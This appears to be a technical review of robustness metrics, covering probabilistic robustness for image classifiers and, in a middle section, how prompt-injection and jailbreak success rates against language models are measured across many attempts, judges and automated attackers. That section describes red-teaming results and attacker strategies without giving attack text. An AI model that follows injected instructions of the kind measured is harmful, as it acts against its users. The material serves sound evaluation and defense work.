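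The CVaR loss min(p(x)/κ, 1) has no such jump, and Raman and colleagues prove that it is learnable whenever the VC dimension is finite. Their bound on the number of training examples grows roughly as 1/κ², so tightening κ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by at least 100. Threshold robustness also becomes learnable if the trained classifier only has to match the best possible score at a slightly stricter tolerance κ*. The bound then grows roughly as 1/(κ − κ*)².

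Another of their theorems applies to adversarial training, which minimizes the worst-case loss on the training set. With enough data, the resulting classifier's threshold robustness error is at most slightly above the lowest achievable adversarial error, whatever the perturbation distribution. For neural networks, that lowest error may be large, so the guarantee can be weak.

Robey and colleagues give a more favourable example, a family that needs only a constant number of training examples at moderate tolerances but more at κ = 0. Both results concern specially constructed families, so neither predicts how much data a real network needs. One can still measure a finished network's threshold robustness on new test images, with the usual error bars.

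### Choosing the least favourable noise

The q-norm and CVaR keep the perturbation distribution fixed and give more weight to its harmful part. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, vary the distribution instead, because testers rarely know what noise a network will meet. Given a set P of allowed distributions inside the ball, an image's score is the lowest probability of a correct answer under any of them:

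s(x) = minimum over ω in P of Pr[ h(x + δ) = y ], with δ drawn from ω

(If no distribution attains the minimum, s(x) is the limit that the probabilities approach.) The network's score is the average of s(x) over images. If P includes the noise that noisy accuracy uses, then

robust accuracy ≤ average of s(x) ≤ noisy accuracy

The proof compares the three quantities for one image x. First, s(x) is at most 1 − p(x), because a minimum over P cannot exceed the value for any member of P. Second, s(x) is at least what the image adds to robust accuracy. If the network classifies every point in the ball correctly, every distribution gives a probability of 1, so s(x) = 1. If it misclassifies any point in the ball, the image adds 0 to robust accuracy, and s(x) cannot be negative. Averaging over images preserves both inequalities.

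If P contains every distribution, the score equals robust accuracy. Whenever the ball contains a perturbation that causes an error, one distribution in P always produces that perturbation, so s(x) = 0. Excluding such single-point distributions doesn't change this for a neural network, because a smooth distribution can put nearly all its probability in the small region of errors around that point.

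The score therefore depends on how tightly P restricts the noise. One natural restriction is to use the same distribution for every image, as with a camera whose noise doesn't depend on the scene. If that distribution is otherwise unrestricted, the minimum is the lowest accuracy that can result from adding the same perturbation to every image.

### What the Gaussian-mixture estimate measures

No one can search all distributions directly, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues search Gaussian mixtures, which combine several bell-shaped distributions of perturbations. A small neural network takes the classifier's internal features for an image, and in some versions the true label, and outputs the weight, centre and shape of each component. The method then draws low-resolution perturbations, enlarges them to the size of the image and squeezes them into the ball. Training adjusts the small network to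 reduce the correct label's lead on training images. The score is the share of perturbed test images that the classifier labels correctly.

The next table gives results for conventionally trained CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 16/255, twice the usual one. All figures except clean accuracy cover only images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Uniform noise | Fitted mixture | AutoAttack |
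|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.72% | 97.21% | 76.29% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.75% | 94.94% | 86.84% | 0% |
| WideResNet-50 | 91.13% | 96.25% | 81.32% | 0.01% |
| VGG16 | 92.28% | 93.36% | 74.53% | 0% |

For ResNet-18, the fitted noise causes errors in 23.71% of copies, and uniform noise causes them in 2.79%. The gap is smaller at a radius of 8/255, with scores of about 91% and 99%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues say the measure shows how robust a network is "at least" under unknown noise. The measure as defined is such a lower bound for noise in P, but the estimate of it is not. Any distribution the search finds gives an upper bound on the minimum, just as any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A worse distribution may exist, so 76.29% is not a guaranteed minimum.

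Their other experiments show that worse distributions exist, even among Gaussian mixtures. The 76.29% comes from noise that depends on both the image and its label. When the noise depends only on the label, the figure is 64.88%, and removing the low-resolution step as well lowers it to 36.92%. They kept that step because training without it was unstable and computationally demanding.

The order of these results also shows that the search doesn't always find the true minimum. Noise that doesn't depend on the image is a special case of noise that may, so allowing dependence can't raise the true minimum. But with seven clouds, the estimates were 84.17% for image-dependent noise and 73.25% for noise that depended on neither image nor label. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the score.

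A Gaussian distribution can also be very narrow, so one centred on an adversarial example would bring the score close to zero if there were no limit on resolution and each image had its own search. The published scores are well above zero largely because one small network has to generate low-resolution noise for every image. They measure what that network can learn, which may have little to do with real sensor noise, which also doesn't depend on the true label.

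ResNet-18 falls from first under uniform noise to third under fitted noise, and ResNet-50 rises from third to first, while WideResNet-50 stays second and VGG16 last. Part of this change comes from the estimator, because the main comparison used each network's own features to generate the noise. ResNet-50's score fell from about 87% to 80.12% when Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked it using ResNet-18's features. Each network's lowest score over four sets of features is 80.12% for ResNet-50, 77.26% for WideResNet-50, 76.27% for ResNet-18 and 74.47% for VGG16. The order is the same as with each network's own features, but the range shrinks from 12 points to less than 6. All four figures are upper bounds, so a better search could change the order again.

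## One attempt or many: success rates against language models

A language model can pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same input. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The failure share works as before, except that the randomness comes from this sampling instead of from added noise. Here a case x is a request or a simulated task, and p(x) is the probability that one attempt makes the model do something it shouldn't.

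### Counting attempts

If attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts on case x all fail is (1 − p(x))ᵏ. Averaging over cases gives

robustness to k attempts = average over x of (1 − p(x))ᵏ

The mean of (1 − p(x))^k over all cases is the expected share that withstand k independent attempts, and the k-attempt success rate is one minus this mean. At k = 1, the mean equals one minus the average p(x), the counterpart of noisy accuracy. As k grows, it approaches the share of cases with p(x) = 0, the counterpart of robust accuracy. Like the exponent q and the tolerance κ, k controls how much rare failures count, but k is easier to interpret because it is a number of attempts. At k = 100, a case counts as half a failure when p(x) is about 0.7%.

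Suppose model E fails on 1% of attempts at every case, while model F fails every time on 1% of cases and never on the rest. Their success rates for the attacker are:

| Attempts per case | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| Model F | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If a model's one-attempt success rate is m and attempts are independent, its k-attempt success rate is at least m, as for model F, and at most 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, as for model E.

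The models differ only when an attacker repeats attempts on the same case. If the attacker makes one attempt on each of 100 randomly drawn cases, the chance of at least one success is 63% against either model, because that chance depends only on the mean of p(x).

A finite k usually distinguishes models better than the limit for large k, which describes the worst case over what the sampler can produce. A sampler that gives every token some probability can in principle produce any text, so p(x) is positive for practically every case and robustness falls to 0% in the limit. Some samplers discard unlikely tokens, which can make p(x) exactly zero.

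### Success rates in system cards

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. The most detailed figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as an email. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents from the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave success rates for several different attempt counts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, Meta had one benchmark without multi-attempt results, and Google had published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3.

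The next table gives some of these rates, from tests that the security firm Gray Swan built or helped to build. The figures for Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviews a newer card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The last column is the ceiling 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, which a model reaches if every case is equally vulnerable.

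| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (10 attempts) | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 attempts) | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 4.8% (15 attempts) | 5.8% |
| Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 6.5% (15 attempts) | 8.6% |
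| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.0% (15 attempts) | 1.5% |

All the rates are below their ceilings, so some cases are more vulnerable than others. For Opus 4.5, all 100 attempts failed in over a third of cases, although 4.7% of single attempts succeeded. The ceilings for the lowest rates are approximate because a published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%.

Rates also vary with the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 gives a 0% attack success rate over 200 attempts in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios.

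### Successful attempts or broken scenarios

For its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. These two measures can rank models differently. "Thinking" here means the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
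| Computer use, July | Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Computer use, July | Opus 4.8, no thinking | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
| Coding, September | Fable 5.1, thinking | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, September | Sonnet 5, no thinking | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |

In both tests, the model with fewer successful attacks has more broken scenarios. The number of broken scenarios differs by only two in each test, so another run might reverse the order.

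Opus 5 with thinking comes close to model F. In July's computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have had at least one success.

A tester who records every attempt can work out the rate for any smaller k. If c of n attempts on a case succeeded, an unbiased estimate of (1 − p(x))ᵏ is

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

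This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one scenario, in 15 of 200 attempts (c = 15, n = 200), which gives an estimated 55% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The average over all 14 scenarios is 3.9%.

### When are two rates comparable?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities have to be comparable, and each rate has to be a valid estimate of its quantity. Confidence intervals don't help if either condition fails, because they account only for chance variation.

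One study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. It generated 392 answers to each request with its own method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one answer per request with the established method. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful (p(x) = 0.01), the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 98%, so the extra tries alone could explain much of the gap.

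Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests at each of 49 sampling settings. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, increased the 49-attempt rate but left the one-attempt rate near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. Many requests became less likely to get a harmful answer, while others went from a p(x) of almost zero to a slightly larger one, so the model became more like E and less like F.

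Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can also make equally safe models look different. If α is the true one-attempt rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose α is 50% for two models. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%, its measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so reporting its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors cause the gap.

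The test requests may not be harmful. In one published test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that sensibly answers such questions gets a worse safety score.

Even rates from one developer may not be comparable over time. Anthropic's reported attack success rate for Opus 5 at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but the September test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it included classifiers that divert some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

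These diversions can largely determine the measured success rate. In September's coding test with Gray Swan's earlier automated attacker, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. But Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. The 9.26% is therefore a fair measure of the deployed system but a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself.

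The September card also corrects earlier results in which runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking. For Opus 5 in the computer-use test, the rate without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, although the diversions may account for part of the increase.

### One greedy answer or 10,000 samples

Testers often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so repeated attempts all produce the same text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a request whose greedy answer was safe but which got a harmful answer in three of 16 random samples. It concludes that a batch of 16 samples has a more than 95% chance of containing a harmful answer. That is too confident, since three in 16 is compatible with a p(x) as low as 4%, which would make the chance about 48%. Either way, the greedy result of zero is misleading for anyone who uses random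 sampling.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 undisguised harmful requests. They tested five fairly small models that had been trained by their developers to refuse such requests. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random samples |
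|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B give harmful answers at the same rate under greedy decoding. With random sampling, Llama at first gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples per request it has done so for more.

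With this many samples, the judge has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The judge must have done better than that on Olmo's answers, or Olmo's figure would be higher than 17.9%. But its error rate may differ between models, so some of the gaps in the last column could come from the judge's errors.

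Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to fool the model, could change p(x) by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when another user words the same request differently.

### Estimating and forecasting rare failures

Plain sampling takes too many draws when p(x) is small, as with images. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

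estimate of p(x) = average over sampled answers a of [ h(a) × P_original(a) / P_modified(a) ]

Here h(a) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the modified model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched plain sampling's estimates using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate a p(x) of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 plain samples would usually contain no failures.

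The estimate is correct on average, but it can be too low in a particular run if the original model has a kind of failure that the modified one rarely produces. It also requires the probabilities that both models give to each answer, which outside testers often can't get.

A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the largest p(x) among many future requests from a much smaller sample. They transform each probability into a score:

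ψ = −log(−log p(x))

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. Suppose −log p(x) (natural log) is 20 for the top request in 100 and 10 for the top request in 1,000. It halves with each tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is 5 for the top request in 10,000 and 2.5 for the top request in 100,000. Over that range, p(x) rises from two in a billion to about 8%.

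Most of their tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute. They used samples of 900 requests to forecast the highest p(x) among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

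In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each request and counted those with useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p(x) would exceed 0.5. The forecasts rely on future requests resembling the sample, and Jones and colleagues checked them only up to about 1,000 times the sample size, far short of the billions of requests that a popular model receives.

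### When attempts are not independent

An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts. If pⱼ is the probability that attempt j succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

With a constant 1% chance per attempt, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 9.6% of the time. If the attacker learns and the chance rises by one percentage point with each attempt, from 1% to 10%, that figure is 43%. The one-attempt rate is 1% in both cases, so it no longer sets a ceiling on the k-attempt rate. Repeated attempts can also alert the defender. Anthropic makes this point about its own tests, which allow many more tries than most real attackers would get.

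A better attacker can matter more than extra attempts. For the September card, Gray Swan ran its earlier attacker and a stronger one, trained for longer, on the same 40 coding scenarios. All four models used thinking.

| Model | Earlier attacker, per attempt | Earlier attacker, within 200 attempts | Stronger attacker, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 (18%) | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 (68%) | 90.93% |
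| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (78%) | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 (78%) | 86.87% |

Against every model except Fable 5.1, a single attempt by the stronger attacker succeeded more often than 200 attempts by the earlier one. Opus 5 fell from second best against the earlier attacker to worst against the stronger one. Both attackers had trained on these scenarios using earlier Claude models, an advantage few real attackers have.

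The same limitation applies to a long run of failures. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, warns that 6,000 failed prompt-injection attempts don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach will fail. If the attempts were independent and of the same kind, 6,000 failures would put the success rate for that kind below 0.05% with 95% confidence, but the bound wouldn't apply to any other kind of attempt.

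## Tower robustness: one probability offered as a common measure

Robust accuracy, noisy accuracy and the measures between them can rank the same networks differently. Mu and Lim propose a single measure, Tower robustness, which is the probability that a network correctly labels a random point in the ball around a random input. This is the same as noisy accuracy. They mainly add bounds that relate it to certified accuracy and threshold robustness, so that testers can put both kinds of result on one scale.

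### The case for a single number

Mu and Lim argue that each existing metric captures only part of robustness. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and proofs give a lower bound, but the gap is often large, and few networks improve on both bounds at once. Threshold robustness needs a tolerance, and testing it also needs a confidence level. They want a robustness score that, like test accuracy, estimates a simple probability and has well-understood error bounds.

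They also have two objections to robust accuracy itself. The first is that theory limits its values to a range too low to be useful. They compare this to losing a very difficult chess match, which doesn't demonstrate mastery. They cite no source for the limit, but it is probably Zhang and Sun's 67.49% ceiling for CIFAR-10, which isn't reliable. Besides, a hard test can still distinguish between networks. In PRBench, AutoAttack left one network with 0% accuracy and another with 46%, although the two had similar conditional scores under noise.

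The second objection is that we can't tell from a robust accuracy of 50% whether the next input has an adversarial example, so even a deterministic metric is a probability when applied to new inputs. This is true of the score, but a verifier can also check the next input when it arrives. If the proof succeeds, the network gives the same answer throughout the ball around that input, though the answer may be wrong.

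### The definition and the tower law

Mu and Lim define Tower robustness as

TR = Pr[ h(x′) = y ], where x′ is within ε of x

The randomness has two sources, the choice of the labelled input (x, y) and the choice of x′ in its ball. The tower law, also called the law of total expectation, separates them. It states that the mean of the conditional means is the overall mean:

E[ E[b | a] ] = E[b]

The paper's example is a carnival game that sends 40% of players to machine A, which pays $5 on average, and 60% to machine B, which pays $4 on average. The overall average payout is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = $4.40.

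For a classifier, a is the labelled input, and b is 1 if the network labels x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. The conditional mean for one input is 1 − p(x), so

TR = E[ 1 − p(x) ]

Mu and Lim make an arithmetic error when they apply the game to robustness. They suppose that half of the inputs have no adversarial examples and that adversarial examples make up less than T% of the ball around the other half. They give the average as 5T%, but it should be 0.5T%. With T = 10, for example, the average is below 5%, not 50%.

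More seriously, the definition doesn't specify how to draw x′ from the ball. A table elsewhere in the paper uses the uniform distribution for related metrics, and readers usually assume it applies here too. The choice matters a lot. At a radius of 8/255, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was tested on images it classified correctly without perturbation. It classified 99.30% of uniformly perturbed copies correctly, but only 6.33% after a ten-step projected gradient descent attack. Both kinds of perturbation stay within the radius, so the definition doesn't give a unique number until the tester chooses a distribution.

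### Ordinary accuracy on blurred data

A perturbed input is the sum x′ = x + t, where t is a random perturbation drawn independently of the image and its label. Adding independent random quantities blurs one distribution with the other. If q(x, y) is the density of the original data and v(t) is the density of the perturbation, the density of the perturbed data is

q′(x′, y) = ∫ q(x, y) v(x′ − x) dx

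Mu and Lim write t − x instead of x′ − x inside the integral, which appears to be a typo. Tower robustness is the network's ordinary accuracy on data from q′. Mu and Lim interpret maximizing robustness as maximizing correctness on a distribution that the user has "melted" to the desired degree.

This reading implies that the highest possible Tower robustness is exactly one minus the Bayes error of the blurred data. For example, suppose two equally common classes each consist of a single point on a line, and the points are one radius apart. A boundary between them gives 100% clean accuracy. After blurring, each class covers an interval two radii long, and half of each interval overlaps the other. A classifier can only guess in the overlap, so the highest possible Tower robustness is 75%.

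Robust accuracy has a lower ceiling, 50%, because each point's ball contains the other point and a classifier can be right throughout at most one of the two balls. Zhang and Sun's ceiling on certified accuracy starts from the same blurring, but it also subtracts an amount for data near class borders. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) writes this deduction as a separate term, which doesn't apply to Tower robustness.

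### The same measure in 2019

More than five years earlier, Wang and colleagues had defined a "total statistical robustness metric" as

E over (x, y) of [ E over x′ of [ 1 if h(x′) ≠ y and 0 otherwise ] ]

With uniform noise, this equals one minus Tower robustness. They also defined the statistically robust risk, which replaces the error count with any loss function, so that a network can train on it. Corruption training minimizes this risk. In an appendix proof, they even use the law of total expectation to rewrite the risk as an average over a blurred distribution. Mu and Lim don't cite this work.

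Wang and colleagues had also measured it. The next table gives their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs. Their radii are in rescaled units, where 0.157 corresponds to about 8/255 and 0.5 to about 25/255. The attack is seven-step projected gradient descent.

| Training | Tower robustness, 8/255 | Tower robustness, 25/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
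|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Corruption, 8/255 | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Corruption, 25/255 | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Robey and colleagues reported the same quantity in 2022 as accuracy on randomly perturbed images. Mangal and colleagues had already defined a probabilistic property over the whole input distribution in 2019, using random pairs of nearby inputs. Blohm and colleagues published another global guarantee in the same year as Tower robustness.

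The new parts of Mu and Lim's paper are therefore the name, the proposal to use the quantity as a common scale, and the bounds.

### Bounds from other metrics

Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. If a proof covers the whole ball around an input, p(x) is 0 and the input adds a full 1 to the average. Every other input adds at least 0. The same argument works for robust accuracy, so

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ Tower robustness

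The gap can be nearly 90 percentage points. The standard network in the table above has a Tower robustness of 89.4%, but the attack found an adversarial example for almost every image, so no valid proof method could certify more than about 0% of them.

Threshold robustness gives bounds on both sides. Let P be the share of inputs with p(x) ≤ κ. Each of these adds at least 1 − κ to the average, and the others add at least 0, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, a share 1 − P of inputs have failure shares above κ, so the mean failure share is at least κ(1 − P). This is Markov's inequality. Together:

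(1 − κ)P ≤ TR ≤ 1 − κ(1 − P)

If P is 0.9 at κ = 0.1, Tower robustness is between 0.81 and 0.99. At the low end, 90% of inputs have a failure share of exactly 0.1 and the network always fails on the rest. At the high end, 90% of inputs have no failures and the rest have failure shares just above 0.1.

Estimating Tower robustness directly takes fewer samples and is far more precise than inferring it from P. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from one perturbed copy of each of 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. Finding P at κ = 0.1 takes at least 29 draws per image at that confidence level, or 290,000 in total, and narrows Tower robustness only to a range of 18 points.

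Mu and Lim acknowledge that finite samples give an unbiased estimate, but they introduce the bounds because the tester needs to control the estimate's variance. Hoeffding's inequality, which they mention as one of the advantages of ordinary accuracy, already does that. For a test set of only 100 images, Wang and colleagues had reduced the variance somewhat by drawing more samples for the images whose outcomes varied most.

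The bounds are still useful when direct estimation is impossible, for example when a paper reports only threshold robustness and nobody has released the network.

### Combining proofs with samples

A more useful idea is to run a verifier first and sample only where it fails. Mu and Lim state that the two kinds of result can be combined, though they don't write out the formula. It follows directly from the average. Let C be the share of inputs with a proof, and let S be the share without a proof that are within the tolerance. Then

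TR ≥ C + (1 − κ)S

Suppose that 60% of inputs have proofs, another 30% are within a tolerance of 0.1, and the remaining 10% exceed it. The lower bound is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.87. Without the proofs, the same network would have P = 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.81. The proofs raise the bound by six percentage points because they guarantee no errors on 60% of inputs, where the tolerance alone would allow up to 10%. The verifier and the sampling must use the same norm and radius.

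Proofs also make direct estimation more precise. If m is the average of 1 − p(x) over the inputs without a proof, then

TR = C + (1 − C)m

Only m needs sampling. In the 2026 verification contest, a verifier certified 66.04% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for one network at a radius of 2/255. One draw for each of the other 3,396 images would estimate Tower robustness on this test set to within 0.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Without any proofs, one draw for each of the 10,000 images would estimate it to within 1.4 points. Applying the estimate to new images adds error from the choice of test images, which the proofs don't reduce.

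An advantage of a common scale is that proofs and random samples can contribute to the same estimate. But running a verifier on thousands of images takes far more computation than drawing a few extra samples, so using proofs this way makes sense mainly when they already exist.

### Does a smaller tolerance raise the lower bound?

A developer can inflate a threshold robustness score by choosing a generous κ. Mu and Lim argue that a developer who wants a better score on their lower bound should instead choose a smaller, stricter κ. The bound is valid for every κ, so nobody can use it to overstate Tower robustness, but a smaller κ doesn't necessarily raise the bound.

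Suppose every input has a failure share of 0.05, so that Tower robustness is 0.95. At κ = 0.1 every input passes, and the lower bound is 0.9. At κ = 0.05 the lower bound is 0.95, which is the exact value. At κ = 0.01 no input passes, and the lower bound is 0.

Tower robustness is the area under the curve of threshold robustness against κ, and this curve explains the pattern. The lower bound (1 − κ)P is the area of a rectangle under the curve that extends from κ to 1. Moving the left edge towards zero makes the rectangle wider but can also make it shorter. As κ approaches zero, the rectangle's area approaches robust accuracy, so the lower bound falls close to zero for a network with almost no robust accuracy.

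Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the effect in real networks. The results include measurements of threshold robustness at three tolerances and direct estimates of Tower robustness, so we can compare the bounds with the direct estimates.

| | Standard | CVaR | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, κ = 0.1 | 77.7% | 82.3% | 74.9% |
| Lower bound, κ = 0.05 | 80.0% | 86.1% | 78.8% |
| Lower bound, κ = 0.01 | 78.4% | 87.7% | 81.5% |
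| Lower bound from all three | 85.1% | 90.4% | 82.3% |
| Direct estimate | 91.3% | 93.8% | 84.2% |

As κ shrinks, the bound rises and then falls for the standard network, but rises at each step for the PGD-trained network. Wang and colleagues plotted each image's failure share for a PGD-trained network and found that nearly all were close to 0 or 1. With shares like these, a stricter tolerance fails hardly any extra images, and the rectangle gets wider without getting much shorter. Their corruption-trained network had many more images with shares in between.

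The differences matter because Mu and Lim propose comparing networks by their lower bounds, with each developer free to choose κ. If each network uses the best single tolerance in the table, the lower bound is 81.5% for PGD training and 80.0% for standard training, even though PGD training has a Tower robustness seven points lower. The comparison favours the network with the tighter bound, just as certified accuracy favours networks that are easy to verify.

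The fourth row removes most of this problem by adding up three strips under the curve instead of using one rectangle. The strips run from κ = 0.01 to 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.1, and from 0.1 to 1, and each is as high as the curve at its left edge. This lower bound ranks the three networks correctly and needs no extra measurements. With more tolerances, the strips would fill the area and the bound would approach Tower robustness, but getting that close would take far more work than estimating it directly.

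### Removing the confidence level

A tester doesn't know P exactly, because the test for each image can be wrong. Let Q be the share of images that pass the test. Let a be the rate at which images outside the tolerance pass by mistake, and b the rate at which images within it fail by mistake. By the law of total probability,

Q = (1 − b)P + a(1 − P)

Solving for P gives

P = (Q − a) / (1 − b − a)

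Mu and Lim have 1 − b + a in the denominator, which is a sign slip. Mu and Lim have posted only one version of the paper, dated 26 August 2025, and it has the wrong sign. From this formula they conclude that, if both error rates are below α,

(Q − α) / (1 + α) < P < Q / (1 − α)

Both bounds are still true. The upper one follows from the correct equation, because Q is at least (1 − α)P. For the lower one, Q is at most P + α(1 − P), which rearranges to

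P ≥ (Q − α) / (1 − α)

This is stronger than the published bound whenever Q is above α. The published guarantee is therefore still true despite the slip, but weaker than it needs to be.

The loss is large at the paper's default settings, κ = 0.1 and α = 0.1. If 90% of images pass, the published formula gives a lower bound on Tower robustness of 0.9 × 0.8/1.1, or 65%, while the corrected formula gives 0.9 × 0.8/0.9, or 80%. Even if every image passes, the published bound is only 73.6%, compared with 90% for the corrected one. The published upper bound is also uninformative at these settings when 90% or more of the images pass, because it is then at least 100%.

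The pair of bounds also requires the tester to control both error rates, and the number of draws this takes rises steeply as an image's failure share approaches the tolerance κ. With κ = 0.01 and 5% error rates, the sample-size formula that Mu and Lim quote gives about 100,000 draws for a failure share of 0.009 and about 10.7 million for 0.0099. If the failure share equals κ, no number of draws is enough.

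A tester with a limited budget can get around this by leaving some images undecided. The lower bound needs only a limit on mistaken passes, so undecided images can count as failures in the lower bound and as passes in the upper bound. Both bounds remain valid, but the interval gets wider.

Finally, Q is estimated from a test set, so a guarantee for new images needs a further margin. This margin is about 1.2 percentage points for a one-sided bound with 10,000 images and 95% confidence. A direct estimate of Tower robustness needs the same margin but none of the other steps.

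### Six training methods on two datasets

Mu and Lim computed their bounds on all 10,000 test images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They did this for networks from six training methods: standard training, PGD training, CVaR training, TRADES and MART (two variants of adversarial training), and small-box training (a form of certified training).

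On CIFAR-10, the CVaR-trained network had the highest lower bound, above 90.6%. PGD training came second at just above 80%. On the digits, every method except standard and small-box training had a high lower bound. Reducing κ raised the bounds more than reducing α did. Mu and Lim present the experiment mainly as an illustration and report bounds but no direct estimates.

Both CIFAR-10 figures must come from settings stricter than the defaults, which can't give more than 73.6%. The CVaR-trained network also seems to differ from the one Robey and colleagues trained, because their published scores would keep the lower bound below 90% for any κ, even with no allowance for testing errors.

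Second place for PGD training is probably an artefact of the bound. It places the standard network lower, but when Robey and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured the quantity directly at this radius, standard training scored higher than PGD training, by 7.2 and 1.3 points respectively. Standard training also scored higher in PRBench's results, by about nine points. Robey and colleagues' figures show how the bound can reverse the order, since at κ = 0.01 the standard network's lower bound falls below that of the PGD-trained network.

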